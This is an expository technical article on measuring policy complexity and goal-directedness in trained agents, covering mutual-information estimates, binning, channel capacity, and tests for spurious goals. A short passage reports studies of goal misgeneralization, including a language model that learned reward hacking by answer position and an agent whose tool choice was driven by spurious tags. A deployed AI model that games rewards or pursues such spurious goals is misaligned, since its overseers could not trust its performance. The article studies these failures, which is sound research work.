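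Detecting the wrong rule can require far fewer cases where the variables differ than correcting it does. If the lamp and arrow differ in 1% of cases, the two robots behave differently in about 100 of 10,000 turns. Conditional mutual information would be at its maximum of 0.081 bits for the arrow and 0 for the lamp, even if the reward lost on those turns were too small for training to correct the robot. A researcher who has only the average reward, or only I(lamp;A), could miss the wrong rule.

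Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods in which an adversary chooses training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. This usually raised the share of levels that separated the goals, and the agents learned the intended goal even when that share started lower. If no levels separated the goals at the start, the adversary could help only if it could create some by editing other levels.

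Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes to reach an object of one shape and one colour, such as a red cross. They then separated the two features by placing the agents in mazes with two objects. The objects covered all 24 combinations of four colours and six shapes, and each of the 276 possible pairs had 100 runs. Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Colour had mattered more in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to find a yellow line went to a yellow gem rather than a red line 89% of the time. The two experiments used different objects and training, and the feature that matters more in one experiment apparently doesn't reliably predict which will matter more in another.

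Brown and Young also trained some agents on one goal and then on a second. After the second stage, these agents were still drawn to features of the first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. Two agents can therefore finish training on the same task, both perform it well, and still choose differently when the task's features no longer appear together.

Recent work finds the same pattern in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A learned to choose answers by their position. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies agents that learned to use web search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The factual questions came with a particular pair of tags. When the researchers added the tags to a mathematics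 question, the agent searched the web. Like repainting the arrow, this intervention changed the cue and left the task the same.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A measure of how strongly a system pursues a goal has the same difficulty. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, which measures how well a goal predicts behaviour. For a given utility function, it takes the most random policy that achieves each level of expected utility. MEG is the average log probability that the best-fitting of these policies gives to the system's actions, minus their log probability under a uniformly random choice.

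Their example is a mouse whose cheese is equally often to its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, MEG is 0.19 nats, or 0.278 bits. The mouse's policy complexity is also 0.278 bits when the state is the cheese's position. The two values agree only because the mouse goes left and right equally often, since MEG, like the entropy regularizer, compares actions with a uniform choice.

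Now suppose the cheese comes on a dish and the mouse always runs to the dish. MEG with respect to the cheese is 1 bit if the two are always together, 0.714 bits if they are together 95% of the time, and 0 if their positions are independent. These are the same values as for the lamp. MEG is also 1 bit if the cheese is always on the opposite side from the dish, because it is as high for a policy that always avoids a goal as for one that always reaches it.

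MacDermott and colleagues list the choice of variables as a limitation of MEG. Every deterministic policy has maximal MEG with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. MEG can also be misleadingly low if a system pursues something that nobody thought to measure. They therefore treat MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and low MEG need not mean that a system isn't goal-directed.

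Distribution shift is another limitation of MEG, because the score depends on the situations that the policy encounters. Two almost identical policies can have very different scores if one different action at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. Policy complexity had the same problem in the example of the robot at the two doors. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that observing how behaviour changes under interventions might distinguish true goals that predict behaviour across shifts from spurious goals that predict it only on one distribution, but they leave this to future work.

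They also suggest that examining a system's internal mechanism could reveal which variables it pursues, in a way that holds up under distribution shift, although they considered such methods immature in 2024. This can work well when the policy is simple enough to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a small decision tree, trained in a grid where the goal and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had not learned to seek the goal, and the agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava.

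Neural networks are harder to interpret. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that mechanistic methods also rest on assumptions about what internal states mean. Suppose a researcher finds a signal inside the robot that is active whenever it is about to turn left. If the lamp and arrow always agree in the data used to interpret the signal, the signal correlates equally with both. To tell which one it tracks, the researcher would still have to show the robot a red lamp with an arrow pointing right.

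## Continuous states and actions: infinite values and the choice of bins

So far the lamp has had two colours and the robot a few moves, but real sensors and motors have continuous ranges. Suppose the lamp now shines white with a brightness uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the robot sets its wheels to an angle between 0 and 1 radian. The rule "angle equals brightness" has infinite policy complexity, even though it is about as simple as a policy that uses the state can be.

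| States | Actions | Policy complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Finitely many | At most log₂ of the number of actions |
| Finitely many | Continuous | At most the entropy of the states |
| Continuous | Continuous, with noise | Finite for ordinary noise, such as Gaussian, but dependent on the amount |
| Continuous | Continuous, without noise | Infinite if the actions spread over a range |

### Why the value can be infinite

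With finitely many actions, I(S;A) still cannot exceed H(A). A robot that turns left when the brightness is below 0.5 and right otherwise has a complexity of 1 bit, although brightness can take infinitely many values. Likewise, a robot with a continuous steering angle and a two-coloured lamp has a complexity of at most 1 bit, because the lamp's entropy is 1 bit.

When both variables are continuous, we can divide each range into bins and compute the mutual information between the binned variables. Binning is a form of coarse-graining, so it cannot raise the value. McAllester and Stratos (2020) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that the mutual information of two continuous variables is the least upper bound of the values from all possible binnings.

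For the robot that copies the brightness, we divide the brightness and the angle into n equal bins each. The brightness bin determines the angle bin, and all n bins are equally likely, so the mutual information between the binned variables is log₂ n bits. This is 3.32 bits for 10 bins and 6.64 bits for 100. It grows without bound as n increases, so I(S;A) is infinite.

The per-state information is also infinite in every state. For a given brightness, the policy puts all its probability on one exact angle. The marginal action distribution gives that angle probability zero, so the divergence between the two is infinite.

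Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, prove in general that I(S;A) is infinite if the state determines the action and some set B of actions has positive probability although each single action in B has probability zero. Their proof considers the event that the action lies in B and is the policy's action for the state. When the robot follows its policy, this event has the same probability as B. If we draw a state and an action independently, the event has probability zero, because the drawn action would have to match the policy's action exactly. Mutual information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the joint distribution from the independent one, and it is infinite when an event has positive probability under the first and zero probability under the second.

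The complexity doesn't depend on how intricate the rule is. A robot that always steers at 0.5 has a complexity of zero. If it adds a millionth of the brightness to that angle, its complexity is infinite, as it would be with a far more intricate continuous rule.

The continuous part of the behaviour can also be rare. Suppose the lamp is on 1% of the time, and the robot copies its brightness when it is on and stands still when it is off. With n bins for the angle and one for standing still, the complexity is 0.081 + 0.01 log₂ n bits. This is 0.18 bits for 1,000 angle bins, and it takes more than 10²⁷ bins to reach 1 bit. The value can therefore be small in any calculation that someone could carry out, even if it becomes infinite as the number of bins grows without limit.

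Bian and Bollt prove a similar result for conditional mutual information, which affects the tests in the previous section. Suppose a noiseless robot's angle depends on two dials that vary independently. Once the second dial is known, the information the first adds about the angle is zero if the first makes no difference, and infinite if it moves the angle through a continuous range. We can therefore use this value to find out whether the robot uses the first dial, but not how much.

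On a digital computer, mutual information is always finite because numbers are stored to limited precision. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) make this assumption for most of their theory in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* But the mutual information then depends on the number format. If the robot stores brightness and angle as 16-bit whole numbers, all equally likely, copying carries 16 bits, compared with 32 bits for 32-bit whole numbers.

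### How noise sets the value

Noise usually makes the mutual information finite, because the state no longer determines the exact action. Suppose the robot picks its angle by adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to a mean that depends on the state. If the means are also Gaussian across the visited states, with variance v, the angles overall are Gaussian with variance v + σ².

The calculation uses differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of entropy:

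h(A) = −∫ p(a) log₂ p(a) da.

Differential entropy can be negative and depends on the units, but the units cancel when we subtract one differential entropy from another. For a Gaussian of variance w it is ½ log₂(2πew). Subtracting the differential entropy of the noise from that of the actions gives

I(S;A) = ½ log₂(1 + v/σ²).

This is a special case of a formula that *On the Theory and Algorithm for rigorous discretization* (Kannan and Tegnér, 2014) gives for any two jointly Gaussian variables.

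With v = 1 and the same rule for turning states into mean angles, policy complexity is 3.33 bits at σ = 0.1, 6.64 bits at σ = 0.01 and 9.97 bits at σ = 0.001. Each tenfold reduction in noise adds about 3.32 bits, so a robot with a steadier motor has a more complex policy by this measure even if it follows the same rule.

The variance v depends on the state distribution. Suppose a robot follows a painted line by steering back towards it at an angle proportional to its distance from the line. On a bumpy floor, the robot strays far enough that v is 1. On a smooth floor, it strays a tenth as far, so v is 0.01. With σ = 0.1, the complexity is 3.33 bits on the bumpy floor and 0.5 bits on the smooth one, although the robot's rule and noise are the same on both.

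The information also varies across states. On the bumpy floor, the per-state information is 2.61 bits where the mean angle is at the centre of its distribution and 5.47 bits where it is two standard deviations away. As with discrete actions, states that require unusual actions contribute more.

The complexity also depends on where the noise enters. Suppose the brightness and the sensor's error are both Gaussian, with variances 1 and 0.01, and the robot sets its angle equal to the sensor reading. The complexity is 3.33 bits if the state is the true brightness, but infinite if the state is the sensor reading, because the reading determines the angle exactly.

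Bian and Bollt found another limitation of adding noise, which is that rules with different slopes can have the same mutual information. They consider rules in which the action, an angle, is the fractional part of k·s, where s is the brightness and k is a whole number. The slope is k, so the angle runs through its whole range k times as the brightness goes from 0 to 1. If the brightness is uniformly distributed, so is the angle. When they add uniform noise of total width ε to the angle, wrapping values past 1 round to 0, the mutual information is ln(1/ε) nats, or log₂(1/ε) bits, for every k.

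This is because the actions as a whole have a differential entropy of 0, and the actions in any one state have a differential entropy of log₂ ε. With ε = 0.01, robots with slopes 1 and 100 both have a complexity of 6.64 bits. But someone who knows the brightness only to two decimal places can predict the first robot's angle well and can't predict the second robot's at all. Bian and Bollt want a measure that reflects this difference.

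### Bian and Bollt's case for binning

They propose binning both variables with the same bin width. With L bins on each axis and slope k, each brightness bin leads to k equally likely angle bins, so the binned mutual information is log₂ L − log₂ k bits when L is greater than k. The table compares this with the alternatives, using 100 bins of width 0.01 or noise of width 0.01.

| Slope of the rule | Exact value | Noise added (bits) | Only actions binned (bits) | States and actions binned (bits) |
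|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | 6.64 | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| 10 | Infinite | 6.64 | 6.64 | 3.32 |
| 100 | Infinite | 6.64 | 6.64 | 0 |

For a general noiseless rule a = μ(s), with bins of width Δ on both axes, they conjecture that the binned value for small Δ is approximately

log₂(1/Δ) + h(A) − ∫ d(s) log₂|μ′(s)| ds,

where μ′ is the slope and d is now a probability density. The first term depends only on the bins and grows without limit as they shrink. The other two depend on the rule and the state distribution. If the robot copies the brightness but the lamp only varies between 0 and 0.1, for example, h(A) is −3.32 bits. With bins of width 0.01, the value falls from 6.64 to 3.32 bits.

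Bian and Bollt prove the formula for the rules in the table when the states are uniformly distributed. For other cases they sketch a derivation and leave the proof to later work. They also checked the formula numerically with 300 bins, and it fitted well for these rules when the states followed a narrow bell curve.

The conjecture covers only rules whose slope has a magnitude of at least 1 everywhere. When Bian and Bollt tried sine waves, which flatten at their peaks, the formula was less accurate, though the binned value still fell as the waves became more frequent. The error can be large. If the robot sets its angle to a tenth of the brightness, it uses only 10 of the 100 angle bins, so the binned value is 3.32 bits, but the formula would give 6.64. Many controllers make gentle corrections like this, so the restriction matters in practice.

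The last two columns of the table also show that the difference between slopes comes entirely from binning the states. If we bin only the actions, the state still determines the action's bin, so the mutual information is the entropy of the binned actions whatever the slope. If we also bin the states, we replace the policy with its average over each state bin, like the coarse action rule earlier.

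This ranking is strange for a measure of policy complexity. The robot with slope 100 needs to know the brightness to more decimal places than the others, but it gets the lowest value. At 100 bins, its value is 0 bits, the same as for a robot that ignores the lamp. Bian and Bollt designed their method to measure how much one part of a dynamical system reveals about another, so it makes sense that a rule gets a lower value when it is harder to predict from rough measurements. The ranking makes less sense if a low value is supposed to mean that the robot does not need to look closely at the lamp.

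### Bins depend on the scale

True mutual information does not change when we replace either variable with an invertible function of it. For example, a brightness of 0.5 and its logarithm identify the same state, and an angle is the same action in radians and in degrees. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (Alomrani, 2021) calls this invariance a key property for the study of neural networks.

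Binned values do not have this property. For the robot that copies the brightness, angle bins of width 0.01 give 6.64 bits if the angle is in radians. In degrees, the same range runs from 0 to 57.3 and contains about 5,730 bins of width 0.01, so the value is 12.48 bits if we bin only the angle.

Kannan and Tegnér illustrate the problem with samples from two Gaussian distributions that differ only in the scale of one variable. The true mutual information is 1.20 bits for both. With bins of width 1, they estimated 1.14 bits on the original scale and 0.97 bits after shrinking one axis by a factor of √2. Some of the difference could be sampling error, but the data also span fewer bins on the shrunken axis.

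A researcher can avoid the dependence on units by giving every bin the same number of observations. Stretching an axis then leaves each observation in the same bin. However, the value still depends on the number of bins, and Kannan and Tegnér found that this method can lose a lot of information. On a distribution with three peaks, a 10-by-10 grid of such bins gave 0.27 bits, while the true value was 0.65 bits.

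If a policy has noise and we have enough data, making the bins much narrower than the noise brings the binned mutual information close to its true value. For the Gaussian robot with v = 1 and σ = 0.1, it levels off near 3.33 bits. For a noiseless robot whose angle has a smooth distribution, once the angle bins are narrow enough, halving their width adds about 1 bit each time.

### What recorded data can show

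With finite data, the estimate can keep rising even for a noisy policy. Suppose a robot ignores the brightness and tosses a coin to decide whether to turn left or right, and a researcher records 1,000 turns with the brightness to many decimal places. Each brightness value appears only once, so the state seems to determine the action. The estimated H(A|S) is therefore zero, and the estimated mutual information is H(A), about 1 bit, although the true value is 0.

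If no state repeats, a table of recorded states and actions gives H(A) as the policy complexity for any policy, whether it is deterministic, noisy or ignores the state. Sorting the brightness into 10 bins would lower the coin-tosser's estimate to about 0.006 bits, according to the earlier approximation for sampling error.

When the recorded actions are all different too, Kannan and Tegnér show that the result for N observations can range from 0 to log N, depending on the bins, though a finite dataset can produce only certain values in that range. A single bin for everything gives 0. If the bins are so narrow that no two observations share one, each state bin goes with exactly one action bin, and the result is log N, which increases as more data is collected. For 1,000 observations it is 9.97 bits, even if the actions have nothing to do with the states.

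Kannan and Tegnér also prove that splitting every bin along one axis in two never lowers the estimate, as the rule for merging states implies. A researcher who tries several grids and reports the largest value will therefore tend to choose the finest one.

Other estimation methods cannot remove the limit altogether. McAllester and Stratos consider any procedure that computes a lower bound on the mutual information from N samples, where the bound is valid at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. They prove that, with at least 50 samples, such a bound will almost always be below 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is about 47 bits for a million samples.

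This is because a researcher cannot tell an infinite value from a large finite one using samples alone. Suppose the dial that controls the lamp has a billion equally likely positions instead of a continuous range. The copying robot's complexity is then 29.9 bits. In 1,000 readings, the chance that any position repeats is only about 1 in 2,000, so the data would almost always look like those from a continuous dial. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to assume something about the distribution, such as the Gaussian shape used above.

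### Quantized actions in simulated robots

Researchers often train a continuous policy with noise and then turn the noise off to test it. Turning it off changes the exact policy complexity from finite to infinite if the actions still spread over a range.

Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, needed a finite number for such policies. They trained agents on eight control tasks with simulated bodies, including a walker, a cheetah and a fish. They rewarded two of their agents, SPAC and LZ-SAC, for action sequences that are easy to compress. SPAC uses a neural network that learns to predict the next action, and LZ-SAC uses a standard file-compression algorithm. They compared these two agents with soft actor-critic and with Leibfried and Grau-Moya's method, which penalizes mutual information one action at a time.

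With the noise off, H(A|S) is zero, so Saanum and colleagues used the entropy of the actions as the mutual information. They sorted the actions from 50 episodes into bins, computed the entropy of the bin frequencies, and divided each agent's reward by that entropy. SPAC had the highest reward per bit in five tasks and LZ-SAC in the other three.

The entropy of binned actions is a valid mutual information between the exact state and a coarse description of the action, but its value depends on the bins. The number of bins was 100 × |𝒜|, where 𝒜 is the action space. It is unclear from this whether each motor was binned separately or all of them together. For six motors, 600 bins in total would limit the entropy to 9.23 bits. A grid with 100 bins per motor would have 10¹² cells, and most recorded actions would probably fall in cells of their own. The estimate would then be close to the logarithm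 of the number of recorded actions, and that number ranged from 6,250 to 25,000 depending on the task.

SPAC's advantage in reward per bit also depends partly on the bin width, though SPAC probably did use fewer distinct actions. Saanum and colleagues observed that it held some motors constant and switched others between two extreme settings. A motor that spends half its time at each of two exact settings has an entropy of 1 bit for any bins that separate them. A motor whose settings are spread evenly has an entropy of 3.32 bits with 10 bins, 6.64 with 100 and 9.97 with 1,000. At equal reward, the first motor's advantage in reward per bit would grow from about three times to about ten only because the bins became finer.

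They also tested the policies with noise, drawing 1,000 actions in every visited state to estimate H(A|S). LZ-SAC then had the highest reward per bit in most tasks. An agent that acts more randomly in each state has a higher H(A|S), which is subtracted from H(A), so its measured information can be lower even if its actions vary widely overall. This could explain why the ranking changed, although the noise also changes the rewards and the states the agents visit.

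### The dispute over binned information in neural networks

A similar problem caused a long dispute about how neural networks learn. In a network without internal noise, the input X determines the activity T of each layer, just as the state determines the action under a noiseless policy. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on 4,096 equally likely inputs and sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. The binned value of I(X;T) rose early in training and then slowly fell. They called the fall compression and argued that it explains why deep networks generalize well to new data.

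Saxe and colleagues then found that the result depended on the function each neuron applies to its input. According to *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), they saw compression in networks with tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, but not in networks with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU networks still generalized well. With tanh, growing weights push more outputs towards −1 and 1, where they land in the same few bins, so the binned value can decrease even if the outputs remain distinct.

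Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that the true I(X;T) could not have fallen. For almost any weights, a tanh network gives each of the 4,096 inputs a different output, so I(X;T) stays at 12 bits throughout training. With continuous inputs, it would be infinite throughout. When they repeated the calculation with smaller bins, the curves approached the constant 12 bits, so the rise and fall that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had measured came from the bins.

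However, Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned value in noiseless networks tracks how closely the outputs for inputs of the same class cluster. They also trained networks with Gaussian noise added to every neuron, which made the true mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. They found that it falls as outputs for the same class move closer together, until the noise makes them hard to tell apart. Suppose a neuron receives four equally likely inputs, three of which belong to one class. It carries 2 bits about the input if its four outputs are far apart compared with the noise, but 0.811 bits if the three outputs for the same class merge.

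They chose the noise with some care. On a standard test with handwritten digits, a network made 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5. Such a test can show that the noise is small enough to leave performance intact, but many different amounts of noise would pass it, and each gives a different mutual information.

Later work made the dependence on the bins clearer. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found more compression in the same ReLU network with bins adjusted to the neurons' activity than with fixed bins. A review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), called estimating I(X;T) in a deterministic network "problematic, if not futile".

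Whether compression helps networks generalize is a separate question. Alomrani notes that invertible networks lose no information about their inputs and can still perform very well. Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a bound on how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. The bound is lower when a layer keeps less information irrelevant to the correct answer, but it also depends on how much information the trained layers contain about the training set. They conclude that limiting the layer's information is one way to control the error on new data, but isn't necessary.

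Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided infinite values by studying networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. They still had to keep the layers small, because with too many neurons each of the N inputs in the sample produces its own pattern, and the estimate settles at log₂ N, as it does with very narrow bins. By their criterion, 10,000 samples are enough for a layer of about ten neurons.

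They trained 375 such networks. In most experiments, I(X;T) ended at least 25% below its peak, so compression does occur when the quantity is well defined and the data are sufficient. But networks that compressed more did not consistently generalize better, and the relationship varied with the task, the network's design and the penalty on its weights. The approach is still used, for example in *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which applies it to the training of language models and acknowledges the earlier objections.

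## Comparing policies: what to hold fixed and what to report

Let I(π, d) be the mutual information between states and actions for policy π under state distribution d. If we measure two policies, π₁ and π₂, each on the states it visits, d₁ and d₂, the difference I(π₁, d₁) − I(π₂, d₂) can come from the action rules, the states, or both. To separate these, we also need I(π₁, d₂) and I(π₂, d₁), which evaluate each policy on the other's states. This requires no new runs if we can look up what each policy would do in any state.

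### Splitting the difference

An earlier example compared two robots that respond to a lamp. The first always obeys, and its lamp is red 90% of the time. The second obeys 90% of the time, and its lamp shows both colours equally often. The table gives the mutual information in bits for these two cases and for the other two combinations of obedience rate and colour frequency.

| | Lamp red 90% of the time | Colours equally likely |
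|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 0.469 | 1 |
| Obeys 90% of the time | 0.211 | 0.531 |

The second robot's mutual information is 0.062 bits higher than the first's (0.531 against 0.469), but the robots differ in both the rule and the lamp. If we change the rule first, the value falls by 0.258 bits, and changing the lamp then raises it by 0.320. If we change the lamp first, the value rises by 0.531 bits, and changing the rule then lowers it by 0.469. The total is the same in either order, but changing the rule has nearly twice the effect when we change the lamp first, because errors remove more information when the lamp is less predictable.

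The usual remedy is to average each effect over the two orders, which gives −0.363 bits for the rule and +0.425 bits for the lamp. These averages don't depend on an arbitrary choice of order, but the rule's average isn't its effect under either lamp. The rule's effect differs by 0.211 bits between the two lamps. This difference comes from the rule and the lamp jointly, and averaging divides it equally between them.

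Averaging can also hide a large effect. The policies LRR and LLR from the earlier three-state example both have a complexity of 0.993 bits if the state weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 for LRR and 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 for LLR. Going from the first case to the second, changing either the rule or the weights first lowers the value by 0.524 bits, and making the other change restores it. The average effect of each change over the two orders is therefore zero. It is safer to report all four values and to use the average only when the two orders roughly agree.

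The two orders do roughly agree for the robots with two doors. On its own states, the robot that takes the lamp route has a complexity of 0.832 bits per decision, and the robot that takes the plain passage has zero. The passage robot would have 0.530 bits on the lamp route's states, and the lamp-route robot would have 0.286 bits on the passage's states. The effect of the rule is therefore 0.301 or 0.286 bits, depending on the order, and about 65% of the difference comes from the state distribution.

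The split measures how much of the difference would remain if we put both robots in the same states. It doesn't explain what causes the difference. The two policies differ only in which door they take, and that choice also leads them to different states, so without it there would be no difference.

The same calculation would help with a penalty like Leibfried and Grau-Moya's, or with Wu and Sims's small grid worlds, where evaluating each agent on the cells that the others visit would take little compute. If agents trained with different penalties still differed on the same cells, the penalty would have changed how they respond, not only where they go. This comparison is difficult because some agents may never have entered some of those cells.

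### A shared reference distribution

With more than two policies, it is simpler to use one state distribution for all of them, such as a uniform distribution, a mixture of the distributions that the policies produce, or a fixed set of test states. Any difference between the values then comes from the rules. The size of that difference still depends on the chosen distribution, and its sign can too, as the reversal between LRR and LLR showed. The lamp-route robot's value is higher than the passage robot's by 0.301 bits on the lamp route's states, by 0.288 on an equal mixture of both routes, and by 0.138 with uniform weights over all 31 states.

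Archer and colleagues objected to uniform weights because they don't reflect how rarely an agent visits some states. Training may also not have shaped a trained agent's behaviour in those states at all. So far we have assumed that the passage robot knows how to obey the lamp. Suppose instead that it has never left the passage and chooses at random among the three actions in the 11 states it has never seen. Its complexity is still zero on its own route, but with uniform weights it is 0.463 bits, which is more than the 0.410 bits of the passage robot that obeys the lamp.

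Those 0.463 bits arise because the robot goes forward in states it has visited before and moves at random in the others, so its action carries information about whether a state is familiar. None of them reflects a response to the lamp's colour. A neural network might not act randomly in unfamiliar states, but its behaviour there would still depend on how it happens to generalize, which was never tested against the reward.

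A mixture of the policies' own state distributions limits this problem. If k policies have equal shares, then for each policy, at least 1/k of the weight is on states from its own runs. Another option is to use only states that all the policies visit, but this would give both robots with doors a complexity of zero. They share only the first cell, and no policy can have a complexity above zero when there is only one state.

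### Channel capacity

The channel capacity of a policy avoids the choice of reference altogether. It is the largest mutual information that the policy can have under any state distribution:

C(π) = max_d I(π, d).

Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, propose capacity as a measure of how strongly a cause can influence an effect, whatever the cause's current distribution. They also use an equivalent form:

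C(π) = min_q max_s D(π(·|s)‖q).

Here q is a reference distribution over actions, and we choose it to minimize the largest divergence of any state's action distribution from q. At the solution, every state with positive weight has the same divergence, C, and no other state has a higher one.

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds this solution by adjusting the state distribution while the policy stays fixed. (The version for policy compression does the reverse.) It starts with any d that gives every state some weight and repeats three steps:

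1. Compute the marginal action distribution, p(a) = Σₛ d(s)π(a|s).
2. Compute each state's information cost, Dₛ = D(π(·|s)‖p), in bits.
3. Multiply each weight d(s) by 2 to the power Dₛ, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

The third step gives more weight to states where the policy takes unusual actions. This makes those actions more common in the weighted average over states, so the action distributions in those states have a lower KL divergence from that average. In every round, the capacity lies between the current mutual information and the largest such divergence for any state, so the algorithm can stop once these two values are close enough.

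Starting from a lamp that is red 90% of the time, the algorithm gives these values for the robot that obeys the lamp 90% of the time.

| Updates | Share of red | Cost on red (bits) | Cost on green (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.036 | 1.786 | 0.211 |
| 1 | 0.728 | 0.193 | 1.075 | 0.433 |
| 2 | 0.592 | 0.376 | 0.718 | 0.515 |
| 3 | 0.534 | 0.471 | 0.595 | 0.529 |
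| Limit | 0.500 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

After three updates, we know the capacity is between 0.529 and 0.595 bits. The actual capacity is 0.531 bits, the value for equally likely colours.

### What capacity leaves out

For a deterministic policy we don't need the algorithm. The mutual information equals H(A), and we can choose the state weights so that all the actions the policy uses are equally common. The capacity is therefore log₂ of the number of distinct actions, however intricate the rule for choosing them is. The robot that turns left for the 512 darkest shades of grey has a capacity of 1 bit, and so does the robot whose 512 shades are scattered at random. The delivery robot that goes forward except when somebody is in its way also has a capacity of 1 bit.

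Capacity is more informative for noisy policies, where it measures how reliably an observer could use the actions to tell states apart if the states occurred in the most favourable proportions. But they may never occur in those proportions. The corridor robot has a capacity of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, which it reaches only if it makes a third of its decisions in the corridor, a third at a red lamp and a third at a green one. In its environment it takes nine steps forward for every lamp, so its complexity over an episode is 0.569 bits.

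For a neural network that receives camera images, the maximum covers every possible arrangement of pixels. For each action, some arrangement will probably make the network choose it with near certainty, even if no camera would record that arrangement. The capacity would then be close to log₂ of the number of actions for almost any such network.

Capacity is also hard to estimate from recorded behaviour, because it is sensitive to the effects of rare inputs and sparse data contain few of them. Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information for this reason. If the delivery robot stops for only half the people in its way, its capacity is 0.322 bits. In 1,000 steps it meets about one person, so an estimate based directly on the recorded frequencies would be 1 bit if the robot stopped for that person and 0 bits if it didn't.

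With continuous states, capacity can be infinite even for a noisy policy. The robot that steers back to a painted line has a complexity of ½ log₂(1 + v/σ²), which grows without limit as we let the robot stray further from the line. Gao and colleagues therefore limit the average squared size of the input, which makes the capacity finite. In practice they set this limit from the data, so the capacity again depends on the observed state distribution.

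### Profiles of per-state costs

A researcher can report the information for each state before averaging, instead of a single number. For the delivery robot, this is almost zero when the way is clear and 9.97 bits when somebody blocks it, a difference that can't be seen in the average of 0.011 bits. The values for each state still depend on d through the marginal action distribution. If people blocked the way half the time, both values would be 1 bit.

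We also have to choose how to divide the mutual information among states. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) notes that the definition of mutual information does not fix a value for each input, and that its two equivalent forms lead to different candidates. One is the divergence used so far, and the other is H(A) − H(π(·|s)), the drop in uncertainty about the action from learning that the state is s. With a lamp that is red 90% of the time, the obedient robot has divergences of 0.152 bits on red and 3.322 on green, while the drop in uncertainty is 0.469 bits on both. Both pairs average to 0.469 bits when weighted by how often each color appears. For a deterministic policy, the second candidate is the same in every state, so it cannot show which states call for unusual actions.

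We can make the profile independent of d by fixing the reference distribution over actions, for example by making it uniform. But with a uniform reference, the profile of a deterministic policy has the same value at every state, log₂ of the number of available actions.

Another option is to compare states in pairs, calculating the mutual information as if only those two states occurred and both were equally likely. For the robot that obeys 90% of the time, this gives 0.531 bits between red and green, and the value doesn't change if red becomes more common. The report would be much longer, since 1,000 states have 499,500 pairs. For a deterministic policy, each pair gives either 0 or 1 bit, depending on whether the two states share an action. The results fully describe how the policy groups its states, but using them to measure complexity requires choosing how to summarize them.

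### Is the dependence a fault?

For policy compression, the dependence on d is part of the theory. If 90% of the lamps are red, the colleague who sends the robot instructions by wire needs only about 469 bits for 1,000 perfect turns, instead of 1,000. If she pays by the bit, the robot's behaviour costs her less.

Lai and Gershman apply the same reasoning to memory. They cite an earlier finding that people's average policy complexity did not rise steadily with the number of images they had to remember, which they interpret as a fixed resource spread over more states. On this view, how a person should divide the resource depends on how often each image appears. They predict that skewed frequencies allow more reward for the same complexity, and stating this prediction requires a measure that takes the frequencies into account.

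The dependence on d is a defect when someone describing a trained agent uses a low value to show that the agent would be insensitive to its surroundings wherever it went. For example, the mutual information for a delivery robot that stops for people and for one that never stops differs by 0.011 bits in a quiet building and by 1 bit in a building where somebody blocks the way half the time, although each robot follows the same rule in both buildings.

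Researchers have a similar dispute about how to measure causal influence. Gao and colleagues imagine a city with very few smokers in which smoking always leads to lung cancer. Smoking has little "factual" influence on cancer there because it explains few differences between residents, but its "potential" influence is large. If one resident in 1,000 smokes and nobody else gets cancer, the mutual information is 0.011 bits and the capacity is 1 bit, as for the delivery robot.

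Gao and colleagues want to measure potential influence, partly because of work on genes, where a state that is rare in the data may be biologically important or become common under other conditions. Janzing and colleagues want to measure factual influence, which reflects the changes that occur often.

Philosophers of biology have argued over the same choice in debates about causal specificity, which is how finely a cause controls its effect. A dimmer, for example, controls a light more finely than an on/off switch. In *Measuring Causal Specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) measure specificity by the mutual information between a cause that someone sets and its effect. They show that this value is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. A policy's complexity is the same quantity, with the state as the cause and the action as the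 effect.

One of their cases is a fruit-fly gene whose RNA copies the cell can cut and rejoin in 38,016 ways, each leading to a different protein. Weber's *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* describes how they compared this process, called splicing, with variation in the DNA among the neurons of one fly's brain. Splicing had a specificity of 15.2 bits. The DNA had a specificity of 0 because all the neurons have the same DNA, just as the obedient robot has 0 in a room where the lamp is always red. A different DNA sequence could still change the protein.

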